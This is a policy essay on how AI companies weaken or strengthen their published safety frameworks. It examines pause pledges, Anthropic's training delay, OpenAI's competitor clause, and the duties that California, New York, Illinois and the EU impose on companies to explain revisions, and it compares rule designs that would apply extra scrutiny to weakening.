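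Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and a B- for its safety framework. The institute still advised it to reverse the "walk-back" in version 3.0 and gave Google DeepMind similar advice about its own pause commitments. Anthropic's overall grade was also C+ in the previous edition, before the change. The overall grade covers many subjects, from watermarks to whistleblowing, so it may not fall when a company drops a central promise. None of the 37 indicators specifically measures how well a company explains a revision.

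Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, including all four it accuses of weakening their pledges. The panel's background is a good reason to be cautious about the grades, which involve a lot of judgment. It matters less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

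The finding also fits two explanations of Anthropic's decision. Anthropic may have correctly predicted that its rivals would not hold back, or, as GovAI feared, other companies may have treated its decision as permission to weaken their own pledges. Telling these apart would require knowing when and why each company decided to change its policy, not just what the policies said by June 2026.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. The researchers also found that companies generally did not specify the capability levels at which they would pause development.

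That result suggests that many of the pledges were vague from the start. But Stelling and colleagues published the study before version 3.0 and scored the frameworks at one point in time, so it cannot show what was lost in any later revision. It also measures only what companies wrote. A company could score low despite taking good precautions that it never described, or score high by making promises it would not keep. The study is also not a fully separate check on the institute's framework grades, because both assess frameworks under the same four headings: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

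### Anthropic's tightening in November 2026

When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, Amodei made a promise resembling the withdrawn pledge. He said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). He did not make this promise depend on what competitors did.

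Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a stricter standard for Anthropic's next generation of models. The company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend, and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

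Anthropic announced other measures at the same time. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

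Amodei openly acknowledged the change and said what the extra time was for, but he was less specific about why the old standard was no longer good enough. Saying that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" largely restates the decision, and Breyer had criticised the FCC for much the same kind of answer. Amodei gives a better reason in his broader argument, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that AI development has reached its "most treacherous stretch" and the industry needs to slow down.

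He could also have relied on more specific evidence. A few weeks earlier, the research nonprofit METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Either fact could help explain why Anthropic needed a higher standard.

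The tightening would pass the majority's test and probably satisfy the duty to explain the change. Heightened scrutiny would be harder to pass, because Anthropic would have to show that slowing down left people at least as safe. Nine months earlier, it had argued that a careful developer might make things worse by pausing while others carried on. A strict test that treated tightening and loosening alike could therefore have blocked, for lack of proof, a delay meant to increase protection.

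The delay is consistent with the February policy. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause but could still choose to, and Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that can accept such a delay without any agreement from its competitors could probably also have kept a promise to make short ones. The delay is weaker evidence that it could have kept the old pledge, which had no time limit.

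WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors did not seem to object to the delay, although one day's trading is not enough to establish that the delay caused the rise. Mowshowitz, however, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that even its best practices remain "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it will make that judgment itself. Unless it writes the higher standard into its policy, it could lower the standard again without revising any published commitment, and outsiders would have no old and new versions to compare.

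## Whether weakening an AI safety framework needs a stricter rule than strengthening it

Developers now have some legal duty to explain revisions to their safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on this, and the European Union has a code that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. The three state laws treat every important revision alike, whether it weakens or strengthens the framework. The European code mostly does the same, but it also sets a minimum that in practice only a weaker framework would breach.

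### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

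The law requires a company to justify adding a round of tests just as it requires one to justify canceling a round. It does not define a material modification or set a standard for a good justification. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. A developer would risk this penalty if it gave no justification, or if it made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless that statement was reasonable and in good faith. But a developer that honestly published a poor reason would probably have complied.

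The explanation can come after the change, which may be too late to matter. Suppose a developer has promised not to release the weights of any model above a certain danger threshold. It could drop the promise and release such a model's weights on the same day, then publish its reasons four weeks later, when nobody could retrieve the copies. Even if the old promise bound the developer until it published a replacement, as the state might argue, the developer could post the new text an hour before the release.

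SB 53 also requires a developer to describe how it updates its framework. If a company's framework promised 60 days' notice before weakening a safeguard, skipping the notice would violate the framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. Developers can therefore already bind themselves to a stricter procedure for weakening safeguards. The notice requirement would also have to apply to its own removal, since otherwise a company could delete it first and then delete the safeguard without notice.

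New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025, and a negotiated amendment was signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's rule on revisions almost word for word. It also creates an office that can add reporting requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office might use this power to demand earlier notice of a revision, but the Act gives it no clear authority to reject one. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text no longer requires developers to publish their safety plans before releasing models.

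The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the same duty from 2028 and adds a yearly independent audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), no other state had required such an audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, which include the duty to justify revisions. An auditor should therefore notice a missing justification but does not have to judge whether a published one is convincing.

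The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to include a changelog entry with every revision, describing how and why the framework changed. The entry must be available at least to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Developers must also give the office an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. It gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, which can include recalling a model.

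The changelog duty covers changes in both directions. But signatories must also keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", which restricts weakening much more than strengthening. They must reassess a framework early if they have reason to think it has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident. They have no matching duty when a safeguard turns out to be needlessly strict, although the yearly assessment might reveal this. But the state-of-the-art minimum depends partly on what the industry does. If every leading developer dropped a precaution, each could argue that the state of the art no longer included it.

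| Rule | Does it treat weakening differently? | When is the explanation due? | Who judges whether it is good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Within 30 days of the change | Nobody expressly; the Attorney General can act if it is missing or misleading |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Within 30 days of the change | As in California; a new office may require more reporting |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Within 30 days of the change | As in California; a yearly auditor checks compliance |
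| EU Code of Practice | Only through the state-of-the-art minimum | With the update | The AI Office, when it assesses compliance |

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

Some developers have written their own rules for weakening a safeguard. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to require less of its own models if another developer released a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, reproduce the clause. OpenAI could use it only if it:

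- rigorously confirmed that the other developer had done this
- judged that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledged the adjustment
- kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- shared information to support that claim

None of these conditions applied when OpenAI raised its safeguards. The condition about overall risk resembles heightened scrutiny, because OpenAI had to find that the change would leave people about as safe as before. But OpenAI made that judgment itself, and it measured safety across the whole industry, so it could make its own model more dangerous if a rival had already created the same danger.

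The clause also affects how the state laws would apply. A company that lowers its safeguards under such a clause is following its framework, and could argue that it has not modified it. If that is right, the company would owe no justification under SB 53, and the clause's own conditions would be the main protection against a bad decision. The Attorney General could enforce those conditions if the clause were part of the company's statutory framework.

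Developers can loosen the escape clauses too. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. From October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It dropped the promise to consult the government first, but said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. In February 2025, it wrote that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept other references to what competitors do.

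### Why competitors are a difficult benchmark

Williams and colleagues at GovAI found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. They think it is generally sensible to ask how much danger a model adds to what already exists, but they object to a company requiring less of itself because a rival is careless. They doubt that a regulator would accept the same argument from an aviation company whose competitor had caused more deaths.

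A developer using this argument has to show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that copying them would add little risk. It may struggle to show even the first. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model required them, although it could run any test it liked. It would know much less about a rival's model. The rival may also keep some of its safeguards secret, so an outsider could easily conclude that they do not exist. A company under commercial pressure is likely to resolve these doubts in its own favour.

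Even with perfect information, the argument that loosening safeguards adds no danger when a rival's model is already unsafe works only for some dangers. Suppose a rival's model will already help a terrorist make a biological weapon. A second unguarded model adds no danger only if terrorists know about the first one, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Accidents, however, increase with the number of people exposed. If one chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot with the same flaw will harm additional people. Each careless developer also adds its own risk of losing control of a model.

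OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer was meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it provides limited protection. If every developer's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and one developer then released a model with safeguards scoring 30, the others could drop to 31 without breaking the promise. Only the condition about overall risk could stop them, and that condition is the hardest to verify. Several companies could also each weaken their safeguards slightly and correctly call their own contribution to the risk minor, even if the combined increase was large.

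Williams and colleagues report no case in which a company has used such a clause to lower its safeguards, so these arguments concern what could go wrong. They are still good reasons to let outsiders see the evidence before a company acts on it. They support special conditions for one kind of weakening, where the decision depends on facts about a rival that the developer may not know and has an incentive to misjudge.

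### Two differences from agency law

Unlike an agency adopting a safety rule, a developer making a voluntary commitment does not have to give reasons that a court can review. It can promise to test every model twice a year without explaining why it chose that frequency. If the same standard applied to withdrawing the commitment, the developer would not have to explain that either. Any duty to explain a weakening is therefore stricter than the standard for making the commitment.

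The state laws require a developer to describe its approach in its first framework, but to give a justification only when it makes a material change. Justice Scalia found no such distinction between first adoption and change in the Administrative Procedure Act. The EU code comes closer to equal scrutiny, because a signatory must justify its risk levels and its triggers for extra testing from the start.

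Because nobody outside the company reviewed the original safeguard, there is good reason to require an explanation when the company weakens it. Outsiders may be learning for the first time what the safeguard was for. But the lack of review doesn't justify presuming that the old safeguard was right, since the company may have promised too much. The same argument applies to strengthening a safeguard, because the earlier, weaker commitment also went unreviewed.

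The other difference concerns purpose. White's presumption in favour of settled policy depends on a statute whose aims the policy serves. A developer that writes a voluntary framework is pursuing its own aims, which include making money, so a reviewer has no comparable reason to presume that the older version serves the public better. Shapiro's argument that a protective statute is not neutral between regulating and doing nothing also does not apply if no statute specifies how much protection the developer must provide.

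SB 53 only partly fills this gap. The California Legislature said that it intended to create more transparency, and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But it does not set how likely such an incident must be before a developer has to hold back. A company that weakens its framework and candidly explains the change serves the goal of transparency as well as a company that strengthens its framework.

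A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May would go further by requiring the state's new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Reviewers could then measure a weakened framework against a public standard, although a developer could still give up any protection above the minimum. Until such a standard exists, the best substitute is the developer's own stated purpose for a protection. If a company adopted a security measure to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights, outsiders can ask whether the weaker measure would still stop them, or why the company no longer thinks it has to.

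### Three possible designs

The following three designs are illustrations that combine features of existing rules:

- One duty for all changes: the developer publishes a justification for any material change within 30 days, as under the state laws.
- A why-change duty for all changes: when the change takes effect, the developer publishes its reasons for the old provision and explains why they no longer settle the matter.
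- Extra steps for weakening: the developer gives 30 days' notice, answers its own earlier findings, and publishes an outside reviewer's opinion. The reviewer cannot block the change. For a strengthening, the developer owes only the ordinary justification.

A developer's framework might promise that outside experts will test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a filter will block advanced biology questions. The developer could strengthen the framework by having outside experts test for hacking ability too. It could weaken the framework by giving the biological tests to its own staff, because the outside tests take three weeks. Or it could make a mixed change, removing the filter for medical researchers whose identity it has checked while starting to monitor all conversations for signs of weapons work.

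| Revision | One duty for all changes | Why-change duty for all changes | Extra steps for weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening: outside tests for hacking | A short reason, up to 30 days later | Must explain why the old tests are no longer enough | A short reason, up to 30 days later |
| Weakening: staff replace outside experts | "The tests take three weeks" is probably enough | Must explain why it no longer needs independent testers | Must also wait 30 days, answer earlier findings and publish a review |
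| Mixed: filter partly removed, monitoring added | Can defend the whole package by praising the monitoring | Must explain why some users no longer need the filter | Depends on who decides whether this is a weakening |

The designs differ most on the weakening. Suppose the outside experts had twice found a serious danger that the developer's staff missed. Under a single duty to justify changes, the developer could complain about the three weeks and ignore this record. The why-change duty would make it discuss independence, though perhaps only in general terms. The third design would require it to address the two dangers its staff missed.

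But a duty to answer earlier findings can also apply to strengthening a framework. The *Fox* majority required an agency to account for findings it contradicts whether it tightens or loosens a rule, and a developer could do the same with little extra work. For example, a company whose staff had outperformed outside experts for years should address that record if it hires more outside experts. In the third design, advance notice and outside review most need a separate rule for weakening.

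Requiring a developer to explain why it changed its safety framework has a drawback even when the change strengthens the framework. To explain why the old standard was not enough, the company has to describe a danger in writing, and its lawyers may worry about how a court will later read that description. Williams and colleagues note that a company that recognises a risk, adds a safeguard and later weakens it will find it harder to claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. Some developers might therefore write as little as possible, or hesitate to put an improvement in the framework at all. Exempting revisions that strengthen a framework would reduce this problem, but someone would then have to decide which revisions qualify.

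### Delay, labels and emergencies

A month's notice gives employees, customers and officials time to object before the protection disappears. If the filter was unnecessary, it also makes medical researchers wait another month. A developer can often avoid the delay by giving notice while a model is still in training. Anthropic decided to postpone training by at least six weeks, which suggests that a large developer can bear a month's delay, though a smaller one might find it harder.

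Advance notice is most valuable when nobody can reverse the consequences of a change, as when a company releases a model's weights. A company that removes a filter can restore it within hours, although someone may have obtained dangerous instructions in the meantime. A rule could therefore require advance notice only for changes that allow an irreversible step, and let developers explain other changes when they make them. This would delay fewer revisions than requiring advance notice for every weakening.

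Mislabelling is a more serious problem for any rule that applies only to weakening. The developer in the example would probably call its mixed revision a strengthening, and might sincerely believe it. A penalty for misleading statements would do little if the law excused reasonable statements made in good faith, as SB 53 does. A regulator could instead count a revision as a weakening if it reduces any one safeguard, much as the nuclear regulator treats the loss of a single emergency function. The developer could then start monitoring immediately and wait only to remove the filter. This fails if the two changes depend on each other, for example if the staff who maintain the filter have to do the monitoring.

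A strict trigger would also catch trivial changes. If every reworded sentence that might reduce protection needed a month's notice and a reviewer, outsiders would have trouble finding the few revisions that matter, and developers would have more reason to avoid precise promises. The duty to explain why a framework changed avoids the dispute over whether the change weakened it, because the duty applies to every change. It has to cover each safeguard separately, though, or the company could again write about the monitoring and leave out the filter. For ordinary revisions, this seems better than a separate procedure that begins with that dispute.

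Sometimes a developer needs to suspend a safeguard immediately. Suppose its framework requires it to give outside testers access to an unfiltered model, and it discovers that hackers have broken into a tester's network. Cutting off the tester would break that commitment, but waiting 30 days would be dangerous. An emergency exception could let the company suspend the safeguard at once, but require it to explain why within a few days and restore the safeguard after a month unless it had completed the normal steps. A competitor's new product should not ordinarily count as an emergency, because waiting costs the company sales without making its own model more dangerous.

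The outside reviewer would need to be independent and have a manageable question to answer. During the Illinois debate, state senator John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. A representative of the industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The final Act addresses Curran's complaint by requiring technical competence and forbidding financial ties or payments that depend on the result. It also gives auditors access to unredacted documents.

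TechNet's objection is stronger if a reviewer must decide whether a weaker framework is safe enough, since experts may disagree even with all the evidence. It is less persuasive if the reviewer only checks whether the developer has answered its own published findings and whether its internal evidence supports that answer. The Illinois auditors will not routinely make this narrower check, because they check compliance. Outside verifiers under a separate New York State Senate bill would likewise check only whether a developer follows its framework. A company could therefore badly weaken its framework and still receive a clean report for following the new version.
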